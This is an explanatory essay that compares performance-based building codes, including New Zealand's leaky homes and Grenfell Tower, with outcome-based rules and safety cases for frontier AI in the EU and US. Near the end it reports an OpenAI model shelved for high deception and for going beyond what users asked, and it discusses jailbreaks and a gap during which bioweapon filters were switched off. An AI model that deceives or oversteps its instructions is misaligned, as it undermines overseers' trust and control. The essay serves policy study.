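# Lessons from performance-based building codes for outcome-based frontier AI regulation

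## Outcome-based rules and how compliance with them is shown

An outcome-based rule states the result that a person or firm must achieve and leaves the method open. Building codes in New Zealand, England and several other countries have worked this way for decades and are called performance-based. Some existing and proposed rules for frontier AI (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest available capability) also require a result, such as an acceptable level of risk, and leave developers to show that they have achieved it.

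Building regulation has a long record with outcome-based rules, including two well-documented failures: New Zealand's "leaky homes", which let in rain and rotted, and the 2017 fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London. This record is relevant to two worries about outcome-based rules for AI, that firms will satisfy them with weak arguments and that regulators will come to serve the firms they oversee.

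### One wall, three kinds of rule

Take a timber-framed house whose outer walls have to keep out rain.

A prescriptive rule states the method, material or design that the builder must use. *E2 External Moisture Acceptable Solution E2/AS1* (2025), a manual from New Zealand's Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE), contains details that such a rule could require. Where a wall's risk score is high enough, the manual calls for a drained cavity, which is a gap behind the cladding, open at the bottom so that rain which gets past the cladding runs down and out. Vertical battens between 18 and 25 mm thick create the gap. Underlay is fitted behind the battens in horizontal strips, each overlapping the strip below by at least 75 mm. If the law made these details compulsory, an inspector could check most of them with a tape measure, and neither inspector nor builder would need to know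 why the overlap is 75 mm. However, a builder with a better wall design could not use it.

An outcome-based rule would require only that a wall resist rain well enough. The builder could choose a drained cavity, brick, or a coating that came on the market last year. Somebody then has to judge whether the wall will work, usually before it has been through a winter.

A management-based rule requires a firm to write and follow its own plan for controlling a risk. Under such a rule, a builder would have to list the places where water might enter a house, decide what to do about each, name someone to check the joints, and keep records of the checks. The inspector would read the plan and the records. A builder could follow the plan and still hand over a damp house if the plan missed a joint that leaked.

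Real regimes mix these types, and some provisions fall between them. Under New Zealand's *Building Act 1991*, for instance, buildings with sprinklers, lifts or similar systems needed a schedule of inspections and maintenance, and the owner had to declare each year that the work had been done. This resembles a management-based rule, except that the owner followed a schedule issued by the local council instead of writing one.

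### Why building codes moved to outcomes

The change in New Zealand began with complaints from the building industry, which by the late 1970s objected to what it saw as heavy-handed regulation. According to Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry*, the government set up a review office in 1982, a Building Industry Commission reported in 1988, Parliament passed the Building Act in 1991, and the new code came into force on 1 January 1993. The main aim was economic. Builders who could choose their own methods were expected to innovate and cut costs, and the gains were expected to spread because almost every other business uses buildings. Britain, Japan and Australia made similar changes at around the same time.

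Mumford (2011), in *Best Practice Regulation*, calls New Zealand's 1991 regime a uniquely pure application of performance-based regulation, where other countries kept a good deal of prescription. But the old prescriptive standards survived as "acceptable solutions", which a builder could follow or ignore, and the law placed a statement of the required result above them.

### The layers of a performance-based code

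A code of this kind therefore has several layers, only some of which are binding. The table shows the two examples most relevant here, New Zealand's clause on external moisture (E2) and England's requirement on fire spreading over outside walls (B4(1)).

| Layer | What it does | Rain in New Zealand | Fire on outside walls in England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Gives the reason for the rule | Protect people from illness or injury caused by moisture from outside | Secure the health, safety and welfare of people in or about buildings |
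| Functional requirement | States what a part of the building must do; legally binding | Clause E2.2 | Requirement B4(1) |
| Compliance guidance | Describes one way to meet the requirement | Acceptable Solution E2/AS1 | Approved Document B |
| Test method | Measures how a product or design performs | Verification methods, such as E2/VM1 for cladding | Full-scale fire test BS 8414, with pass criteria in a report called BR 135 |
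| Alternative solution | Departs from the guidance and must meet the requirement on its own merits | A design backed by evidence that satisfies the council | Any other way of demonstrating that the wall meets B4(1) |

New Zealand's code has one more binding layer, the performance criteria, which break the functional requirement into parts. For example, one criterion requires roofs to shed rain and melted snow. Part B of England's Building Regulations, which covers fire, has no such layer, so the designer goes straight from a one-sentence requirement to optional guidance.

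The guidance in E2/AS1 covers only timber-framed buildings up to three storeys and 10 metres high, and only the details it shows, so alternative solutions are routine. MBIE's *Different ways to comply with the Building Code* notes that many buildings rely on them, particularly complex projects and renovations.

### What following the guidance is worth in law

Suppose the official guidance contains a mistake, and a builder follows it to the letter. Does the building comply?

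New Zealand's 1991 Act obliged councils to accept an approved document as establishing compliance with the provisions it covered. It also barred civil claims against a council or private certifier who relied on such a document in good faith. The *Building Act 2004*, which replaced it, keeps the principle. A council "must accept" compliance with an acceptable solution, and a person who follows one must "be treated as having complied" with the matching part of the code. If the ministry later withdraws the solution, the withdrawal is not retrospective. The builder is therefore protected under the Act even if the wall is not dry, and someone else bears the cost of the official mistake.

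The 2004 Act also allows the government to make regulations that permit only one way of meeting a given provision. An acceptable solution named in such regulations stops being guidance and becomes a prescriptive rule.

In England, a building can follow the guidance in the Approved Documents and still breach the Building Regulations, as the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) points out. Under section 7 of the Building Act 1984, in *Part I Building Regulations*, the guidance serves only as evidence. A builder who departs from an approved document does not automatically break the law, but an opponent in court may rely on the departure as "tending to establish liability". Proof that the builder followed the document tends to count against liability. In the wording reprinted in HM Government's *Fire Safety Approved Document B* (2026), a consultation copy, following the guidance means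 that the fire requirements "will probably be satisfied".

An English designer who has followed the guidance line by line must therefore still consider whether the finished wall resists fire adequately, but many never did. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that construction professionals routinely treated the guidance as a definitive statement of the law. It thought this inevitable when guidance is written in prescriptive terms without a clear warning, and added that many professionals lacked the competence to choose materials based on the general wording of the requirements. In New Zealand, too, people in the industry often confuse the clause with its acceptable solution, according to BRANZ's guide for designers, *E2 and E2/AS1*. The confusion does less legal harm there, because following the solution is enough to comply.

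### How much rests on "adequate"

Under functional requirement E2.2, as printed in the Department of Building and Housing's *E2 External Moisture*, buildings must provide "adequate resistance to penetration by, and the accumulation of, moisture from the outside". Under the other functional requirement, B4(1), external walls must "adequately resist the spread of fire", whether the fire is climbing the building itself or threatening its neighbours. What counts as adequate depends on how tall the building is, what it is used for and where it stands.

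Neither requires perfection. Some rain gets behind most claddings, which is why drained cavities exist. Building CodeHub's *Building Code Clause E2*, an official summary, describes the aim as preventing "undue" dampness or damage. One of the performance criteria also requires "due allowance" for the consequences of failure and for uncertainties in construction. That is sensible, but deciding how much allowance is "due" takes judgement, just as deciding how much dampness is "undue" does.

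The Grenfell Tower Inquiry assumes that the drafters of B4(1) chose the word "adequately" because one sentence had to cover every kind of building. Its example is a tall block of flats with a "stay put" policy, under which residents remain in their homes unless the fire is in their own flat. If the block is built entirely of concrete, flames from one window can still curl back into the flat above, but the Inquiry regards that as acceptable because only a few people would have to leave. If the same block is wrapped in a continuous layer of combustible material, fire can spread across the outside of many flats at once, and the wall is unlikely to be adequate unless everyone under threat can get out quickly and safely. Whether a wall is adequate therefore depends on the alarms, the stairs, the residents and the fire service's access, most of which a cladding designer does not control and may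 not know about.

Mumford concludes that a regime which demands "adequate" safety without defining it relies more heavily on expert judgement than a regime of prescriptive standards refined over years of trial and error. But Mumford also notes that the stated goals can be more or less specific, so outcome-based rules need not be vague. A code could, for example, set a maximum moisture content for the timber frame and still leave the design of the wall open. Drafters use "adequate" when no single number would suit every building, or when nobody knows the right number.

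### Showing that a design complies

A designer who does not follow the guidance has to persuade someone else that the work will meet the code. In New Zealand that is the building consent authority, usually the local council, which must be satisfied of this "on reasonable grounds". The council therefore decides both what counts as adequate and how much evidence is enough.

Under MBIE's *Alternative solutions for compliance with the Building Code*, applicants identify the parts of the project that the guidance does not cover, list the code clauses that apply to those parts, gather evidence for each clause and present the council with "a strongly argued case". The council may call in outside experts to assess it. The ministry's list of usable evidence includes calculations, test results, the record of the same material on similar sites, expert opinion, a council's earlier acceptance of a comparable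 product, and the manufacturer's own trade literature. These differ greatly in strength. An earlier acceptance is only as good as the reasoning behind it, yet even a poor decision can be used as evidence in later applications.

The result is close to what engineers in other fields call a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A small safety case for the rain example might look like this.

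- **Claim.** On this site, rain will not make the rooms of this house damp enough to harm the people in them.
- **Argument.** Wide eaves keep most rain off the walls. Sealed joints stop most of the rest. The little that gets through dries out before it can rot the frame or reach the rooms.
- **Evidence.** Ten years of local wind and rain records, a laboratory spray test on a sample of the wall, and moisture readings from five houses with the same cladding.

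The case could fail even if every item of evidence here is accurate. The laboratory sample may have had no window, and walls like this one leak at their windows, or the five houses may stand in a drier town. A checker who only confirms that the laboratory is reputable and the paperwork complete will find neither fault. To find them, the checker must test the links between evidence, argument and claim, which requires knowing roughly as much about wet walls as the designer does.

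### Capture, incompetence and fraud

Regulatory capture, in which a regulator or checker comes to serve those it oversees instead of the public, is only one reason a bad case gets through. An inspector who approves the wall because nobody taught her about windows is incompetent. A manufacturer that secretly has the laboratory test thicker cladding than it sells commits fraud, and the inspector is one of the victims. An inspector is captured if she has the skill and the facts to see the problem but passes the wall because her office depends on the builder's fees, or because years of working with builders have led her to see their convenience as the point of the job. This can happen without a bribe, and she may not notice it herself.

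All of these failures result in the same damp house, so no one can tell from the damp alone which of them occurred. That matters because they need different remedies. Training helps an inspector who lacks knowledge, but fixing capture requires changing who pays the inspector, who appoints her or who reviews her decisions. One failure can also lead to another, since an inspector who depends on a firm's goodwill has little reason to learn how to catch its mistakes.

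People disagree about whether outcome-based rules are a good idea for frontier AI, and there are three main views. Supporters say these rules suit a fast-moving technology because any list of required methods would soon be out of date. Critics say they invite weak arguments and regulatory capture, because the firm writes the case for its own product and usually knows more about it than the people who check it. Others say the form of the rule matters less than who checks compliance and how skilled, well funded and independent they are.

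## What frontier AI laws ask developers to show

Neither the European Union nor any US state has a law in force that requires developers to convince a regulator that a frontier model is safe before releasing it. The EU comes closest. Companies that have signed its code of practice must give a regulator written reasons why they consider a model's risks acceptable, but they can release the model without waiting for an answer. California mainly requires developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that start to take effect on 1 January 2027. The US federal government runs a voluntary testing scheme that has come to work much like a licence, and three bills in Congress would let the government block a model.

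Suppose a developer finds that its new model gives a novice noticeably more help with making a dangerous virus than its last model did. The developer has added filters to block such requests and thinks they work well enough. The law that applies determines whether the developer has to defend that judgement, and to whom.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, these duties apply to any company that used at least 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, can also designate smaller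 models as having systemic risk.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes these duties as broadly worded and without specific compliance measures. Legislators left the detail to a code of practice because generative AI was so new.

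Article 55's duty to mitigate risk is outcome-based, but it is vaguer than England's fire requirement, B4(1), which at least includes the word "adequately". The Article does not state how much mitigation it requires. The developer of the virus model can be fairly sure that doing nothing would breach the Act, but it cannot tell from the Article alone when it has done enough.

### How a signatory decides that a risk is acceptable

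The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, deals with this problem for the companies that sign it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed its Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined. The chapter covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. Commitments 4 and 7 set out how signatories judge these risks and report their judgements.

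1. The company defines tiers for each risk, usually in terms of what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. A tier for the virus risk might be "enables a novice to complete most of the laboratory steps".
2. It explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why that approach is sound.
3. It tests the model and applies its criteria with a safety margin, to allow for errors in the tests and for safeguards that turn out weaker than expected.
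4. It goes ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. If it does not, it must add safeguards or restrict or withhold the model, and then assess the risks again.
5. It sends the AI Office a report with a detailed justification for its decision. The report also has to describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would stop holding.

The report is effectively a safety case, though it isn't called one. For the virus model, the claim would be that the risk is acceptable, the argument would be that the filters stop nearly everyone who could misuse the model, and the evidence would be the results of attempts to get past them. The justification might no longer hold if someone published a reliable way around the filters.

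However, the signatory sets the tiers itself. A builder in the same position would write their own definition of adequate protection from damp and then show that the wall meets it. The Code limits this freedom by requiring signatories to give reasons for their tiers, which the AI Office can read and question. Signatories still mostly write a plan and follow it, so the Code is mainly management-based, although its central requirement, that risk be acceptable, is outcome-based. The Code also contains some prescriptive rules, such as the deadlines of two days for reporting a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach.

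The AI Office does not approve models before release. If it finds the justification for the virus model weak, the Commission has to use its powers under the Act, which let it demand information, evaluate the model itself, and require the provider to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101 it can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Kodama and Chen, writing in January 2026, gave August 2026 as the start of enforcement, so the Commission has had at most a few months to use these powers.

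### What following the Code is worth in law

Article 55 lets providers rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one gains a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities must start by assuming it meets the duties the standard covers.

The Code carries no such presumption, and its statement of objectives states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Signatories do get a practical benefit. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* reports that the Commission has indicated it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the Code, and that they can count on "increased trust". The Commission could change this policy, however.

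The Code is closest to England's Approved Documents, which are evidence of compliance but not conclusive. A signatory could follow every measure in the Code and still breach Article 55. New Zealand's acceptable solutions are much stronger, because a council must accept them as proof of compliance. A harmonised standard would fall between the two, because following it would create a presumption of compliance that can be rebutted.

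A company that refuses to sign the Code, as Meta did, is in the position of a designer with an alternative solution. Article 55 requires it to show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. In guidelines that Kodama and Chen quote, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. The Commission also warns that the company may face more requests for information and for access to its models.

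### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Its stricter duties apply only to those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These large developers must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that covers several topics, including how they assess catastrophic risk and secure their models against theft. The law sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessment when they release a new frontier model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

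SB 53 requires the framework to describe the developer's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but it does not set those thresholds or require the risk to be acceptable. If the virus model's developer has a framework that permits release at that level of capability, and follows it, the release is lawful under SB 53 even if most biologists would call the threshold reckless.

The state attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a compliant document, makes false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident or departs from its own framework. A court could therefore decide whether the developer was honest and kept its promises, but would have no occasion to decide whether those promises were good enough. Penalizing departures from the framework also gives developers a reason to promise little, because vague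 commitments are harder to break than precise ones.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both combine a management-based rule with disclosure duties. Kodama and Chen describe the RAISE Act as quite similar to SB 53, but with more detailed frameworks and a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours instead of 15 days. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

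New York came close to adopting an outcome-based rule. The version of RAISE that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final text closely follows SB 53 and omits that prohibition. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a similar clause. CSIS observes that the most demanding state proposals failed, while more modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law.

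Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which goes further than the other two laws in requiring large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Such an audit can confirm that a developer followed its plan without establishing whether the plan was adequate. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the penalties as up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the attorney general can enforce them. The framework and audit duties do not begin until 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm expects the three state laws to act as a national standard because developers release the same models everywhere.

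### The federal testing scheme

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order instructs agencies to build a classified set of tests for cyber capability alone. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and under section 3(c) nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence. The tests don't cover viruses, so the hypothetical developer would not have to show anything about its filters.

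In practice the scheme has been less voluntary than the order suggests. On 12 June the government used export controls to bar non-US citizens from Anthropic's two most powerful models, and Anthropic took both off the market until 1 July. By late June OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was also waiting for government approval, according to Lee (2026) in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one.

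A licence determines who must approve a release, but not whether the applicant has to show a result, a method or a plan. The public does not know what the Trump administration's framework requires, because the administration reportedly finalised it in early August and did not publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy seeking information about the framework. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models it covers as unknown to outsiders. A building owner would be in a similar position if the council refused consents under an unpublished code.

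In September 2026, the heads of six companies signed a separate White House accord, which is also voluntary. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that it commits the companies to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that in December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The companies write those standards themselves, so the accord resembles a management-based rule without legal force.

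### Bills before Congress

None of the three main federal proposals has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They would leave stronger state laws in place.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Under both bills, independent verification organisations would do the testing. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies. It would require models to meet government safety standards and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. The government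 could also require companies to keep the growth of their models' capabilities within stated bounds. Emergency powers to halt a model would start almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

Under the MONITOR Act or the SAFE AI Act, the developer of the virus model would need to satisfy someone else that the model was safe enough. It is less clear whether the developer would have to argue for this, because that depends on the government's standard. It would have to if the standard were "no unacceptable risk of mass casualties", but if the standard were a maximum score on a fixed set of biology tests, it would only have to report the model's score.

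Who sets the level of risk is also central to a September letter to Senate leaders from a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and Consumer Reports. In it, the coalition asks for binding standards set by "the government, not AI companies". Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026).

### The rules compared

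The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Measure and status | Who sets the acceptable level of risk | Who reads the developer's reasoning | Can anyone reject it? | Penalty | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code.** Act in force; Code voluntary | The Act gives no level; signatories set and justify their own | European AI Office | No approval step, but the Commission can require changes or withdrawal | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Act outcome-based; Code mainly management-based |
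| **California SB 53.** In force | Developer | The public; a state office receives summaries on internal use | No; the attorney general can sue over false statements or broken commitments | Up to $1 million per violation | Management-based, with disclosure |
| **New York RAISE Act.** Enacted; starts 1 January 2027 | Developer | The public and state officials | No; similar to California | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Management-based, with disclosure |
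| **Illinois SB 315.** Enacted; starts 1 January 2027, with framework and audits from 2028 | Developer | The public and a yearly auditor | No; the auditor checks compliance | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Management-based, with disclosure |
| **Federal testing scheme.** Voluntary; terms unpublished | Government, for cyber capabilities | Federal agencies | Not under the order; in practice the government has held up releases | None in the order | No binding rule; works like a licence |
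| **White House accord.** Voluntary | Developer | External auditor and board committee | Only the company itself | None | Management-based in form |
| **FRONTIER Act.** Bill, not law | No binding federal standard | Independent verification organisations | Government could block a model | Blocked release | Evaluation, with a power to block |
| **MONITOR Act.** Bill, not law | Regulator, through its approvals | Verification organisations and the regulator | Yes, before release | No release without approval | Licence |
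| **SAFE AI Act.** Discussion draft, not law | Government | Government evaluators | Yes, before release | Blocked release; liability to third parties | Depends on the standards the government writes |

The fines differ more than they appear to in the table. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $300 million in Europe, but at most $1 million per violation in California for breaking its own framework.

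The state laws require a developer to publish a plan, follow it and tell the truth about it, so "argue your model is safe enough" describes them poorly. The phrase fits the EU Code much better, although signing is voluntary and signatories decide what "enough" means. Experience with performance-based building codes is therefore most directly relevant to the EU Code, to companies that must show the Commission another way of complying with Article 55, and to any law Congress might pass.

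## The case for asking developers to argue that a model is safe

Supporters of outcome-based rules for frontier AI argue that nobody knows for certain which safety measures work, so a law that names particular measures may well name the wrong ones. But a regulator can still state the result it wants, make developers explain how they have achieved it, and reject bad explanations.

Two papers led by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford, set out this position in detail. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) discusses what form the rules should take, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) discusses how a developer could show that it has met them.

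### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues contrast specific rules, such as a fixed protocol for testing models, with general principles, such as a requirement to reduce risks to an acceptable level. They use "principle" to cover both outcome-based and management-based rules.

They think a government can choose a different kind for each requirement, depending on how well people understand the risk, whether anyone knows what behaviour would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and whether the firms' interests match the public's. They then ask whether the legislature, the regulator or a standards body should fill in the detail.

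They applied these questions to nine safety practices from a 2023 UK government paper and concluded that lawmakers could already specify what kinds of information developers must report about their models. Test results, however, depend on "elicitation", the work of getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools and extra training. The best approach varies between models, and the developer's own staff know most about it, so Schuett and colleagues would keep testing requirements general even in voluntary standards.

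They make three recommendations for the early years of regulation:

1. Require developers to follow high-level principles, such as keeping risk acceptable.
2. Have regulators and independent third parties watch closely how developers do this. Regulators would need investigative powers, might require a safety case before each deployment, and might even station staff in developers' offices.
3. Build up regulators' capacity urgently, until they can judge a safety case without outside help.

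The requirements should become more specific as good practice emerges and regulators learn. Nuclear regulation in the United States moved in the opposite direction, from detailed rules towards principles from the 1990s, because the rules had burdened operators without preventing the accident at Three Mile Island. Schuett and colleagues point out that nuclear regulators initially knew more than the industry, because the US military first developed the technology, whereas in AI the companies know more.

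### The seven assumptions

The recommendations rest on seven assumptions:

- **A.** People understand the risks of frontier AI poorly, and the risks change quickly.
- **B.** Many safety practices are still immature.
- **C.** Frontier developers are best placed to invent better ones.
- **D.** Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
- **E.** Regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information.
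- **F.** Regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules.
- **G.** Frontier developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty.

If one or more of these is wrong, Schuett and colleagues write, a more rules-heavy approach might be preferable.

Assumptions A and B are the reason not to write detailed rules yet. They are also a reason to doubt any developer's argument that its model is safe, because the developer relies on the same immature science. The proposal therefore depends most on F. F is plausible because a reader can often find a flaw in an argument without being able to write a better one. Schuett and colleagues suggest that regulators who lack the knowledge to judge an argument ask independent experts.

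Under D, they concede that market pressure will probably lead developers to spend too little on safety. They are unsure whether this favours principles or rules, because a company that would interpret a principle to suit itself might also look for loopholes in a rule, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions tests. They propose close oversight in response, but under E they accept that regulators know less than the companies and warn that industry could capture them. Regulators would thus need expertise they don't yet have to catch developers who have a motive to mislead them. A government that adopted the principles without paying for the oversight would leave out the part of the proposal that deals with bad incentives.

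Schuett and colleagues also cite Peter May's 2003 article on New Zealand's "saga of leaky buildings" in two footnotes listing works on principle-based and performance-based regulation. Their defence of F does not discuss the case, although New Zealand's councils had to make the kind of judgement that F describes.

### When a safety case beats a precise rule

A safety case has to be about the outcome, so a developer must explain why its test results mean the system is safe enough, not just list the tests it ran. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise.

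Regulators of nuclear sites, petrochemical plants and railways already have to approve a safety case, a firm's argument that its facility is safe, before they license the facility. Buhl and colleagues trace the practice to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics argued that design rules had not made firms examine the safety of their whole system. They admit there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

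They list six conditions under which safety cases are preferable to precise rules:

- Experts have little confidence about which specific actions would make the risk acceptable.
- Rules are slow and difficult to change once they exist.
- Developers have much better information and expertise than regulators.
- The activity is risky enough to justify the extra cost.
- The requirement covers only a few developers and systems, so reviewers have time to be thorough.
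- Those developers can afford the work and the legal uncertainty.

Buhl and colleagues think frontier AI fits these conditions well on the whole. They are least sure about the level of risk, on which experts disagree, but they find it hard to rule out that future systems will be very dangerous.

They do not count resistance to regulatory capture as an advantage of either method. Companies can lobby over a rule while officials write it. Safety cases give officials more room for favouritism at each review, and a regulator that never has to work out good practice for itself may come to depend on the industry's account of it.

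Buhl and colleagues also suggest how safety cases could lead to rules. The first developer to reach a new level of capability would have to argue its case from scratch. If its safeguards proved sound, the regulator would turn them into precise requirements for later models at that level. Only developers moving beyond that level would need new arguments. For example, if the developer of the virus model from the previous section persuaded a regulator that its filters were good enough, the next company with an equally capable model would have to install filters that passed the same tests. This would save effort and make compliance easier to check, but it would also spread any mistake in the first review to every company that followed.

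Their position is strongest on dangers that nobody has solved. If a rule only lists required safeguards, a developer can comply with every item and still release a model with a danger that the drafters did not foresee. Under an outcome-based rule, a developer that cannot show its model is safe enough is not allowed to release it, even if nobody yet knows how to show this. Buhl and colleagues accept this consequence for sufficiently advanced systems. They want developers to start writing safety cases now, but warn decision-makers not to rely on them until the methods are more robust.

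### A worked example

The simplest way to argue that a model does not materially help a novice cause mass harm is what Buhl and colleagues call an inability argument, which holds that the model is not capable enough to be dangerous even if someone tries to misuse it. In their sketch, a risk is unacceptable if the model has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The developer picks capabilities that a model would need to cause such an event, sets a limit for each, and presents test results showing that the model stays below them.

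They expected inability arguments to stop working as models improved, and for Anthropic this happened the following year. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could no longer confidently rule out that its most advanced models would help people with a basic scientific education develop biological and similar weapons. From then on it had to argue that its safeguards would prevent such help.

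Anthropic made that argument in its first Risk Report, published in February 2026. The part about known chemical and biological weapons can be reduced to a small safety case:

- **Claim.** With its safeguards in place, the model adds very little to the risk that a novice will make such a weapon.
- **Argument.** Filters block dangerous exchanges as they happen. Later monitoring finds some of what the filters miss. Security measures stop thieves from copying the model and running it without filters.
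- **Evidence.** The company pays outsiders to find ways past the filters, gathers intelligence on people who might misuse the model, and examines how easily they could find a "universal jailbreak", a technique that defeats the filters on a wide range of questions.

The argument took for granted that the filters were running on all the traffic that mattered, and this assumption proved false. A sceptical reader would probably attack the evidence on jailbreaks before questioning that assumption, and the report's overall assessment gives jailbreaks several sections.

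According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting meant for internal use had disabled the filters for contractors who rated the models' answers. The filters were off from May 2025 to April 2026, which affected about 50,000 people. The same setting turned off logging, so monitoring could not catch what the filters missed. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less skilled kind of attacker.

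Anthropic disclosed this in its second Risk Report, in August 2026. It had used another of its models to search the transcripts. Its staff then read the 62 high-risk transcripts that came neither from its own teams nor from deliberate safety testing, and a sample of the high-risk ones from testing. They found no clearly concerning misuse. The company considered it very unlikely that the gap had increased the real-world risk, but it corrected February's rating from "very low" to "low", partly because finding this gap made it seem more likely that there were others it didn't know about.

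Even if everything in the February report about jailbreaks was accurate, the conclusion would not have followed. An outside reviewer who only checked each piece of evidence would have missed the problem. To find it, the reviewer would have had to ask for a list of every route by which people could reach the models and check the filters on each. In the spray test on a wall without a window, the fault is also in what the tester left out.

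Supporters of safety cases can reply that the format helped by making clear which conclusion Anthropic had to revise once it found the gap. Still, a rule requiring filters and logs on all traffic, with any exceptions recorded, would have been easier to check. Regulators could now write such a rule, and Buhl and colleagues expect safety cases to be useful in this way over time.

When a developer still relies on an inability argument for a less capable model, the weak point is inferring from test results what a determined person could do. Developers may assume that novices lack "tacit knowledge", the practical skill that written instructions do not convey. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) dispute how much protection this lack of skill gives. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist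 who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive.

### Whether developers' own standards have stopped a release

OpenAI has held back a finished model at least once because it failed the company's own safety standards. On 28 September 2026 it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (CNA, 2026), a Reuters story, reports that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception. It would also go beyond what a user had asked for without checking back.

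In August, OpenAI slowed work on an upcoming Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's written safety plan, the Preparedness Framework, required the slowdown until OpenAI had the right safeguards.

These decisions favour the supporters' view because they show that a developer's own tests can produce unwelcome results and that its managers will sometimes act on them, at a commercial cost. However, OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision itself, and it may have had reasons besides the test results. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if the company had not paused some of its work in August.

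Developers can also change their standards. In August OpenAI was rewriting the framework that had just slowed Astra. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. It reasoned that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued.

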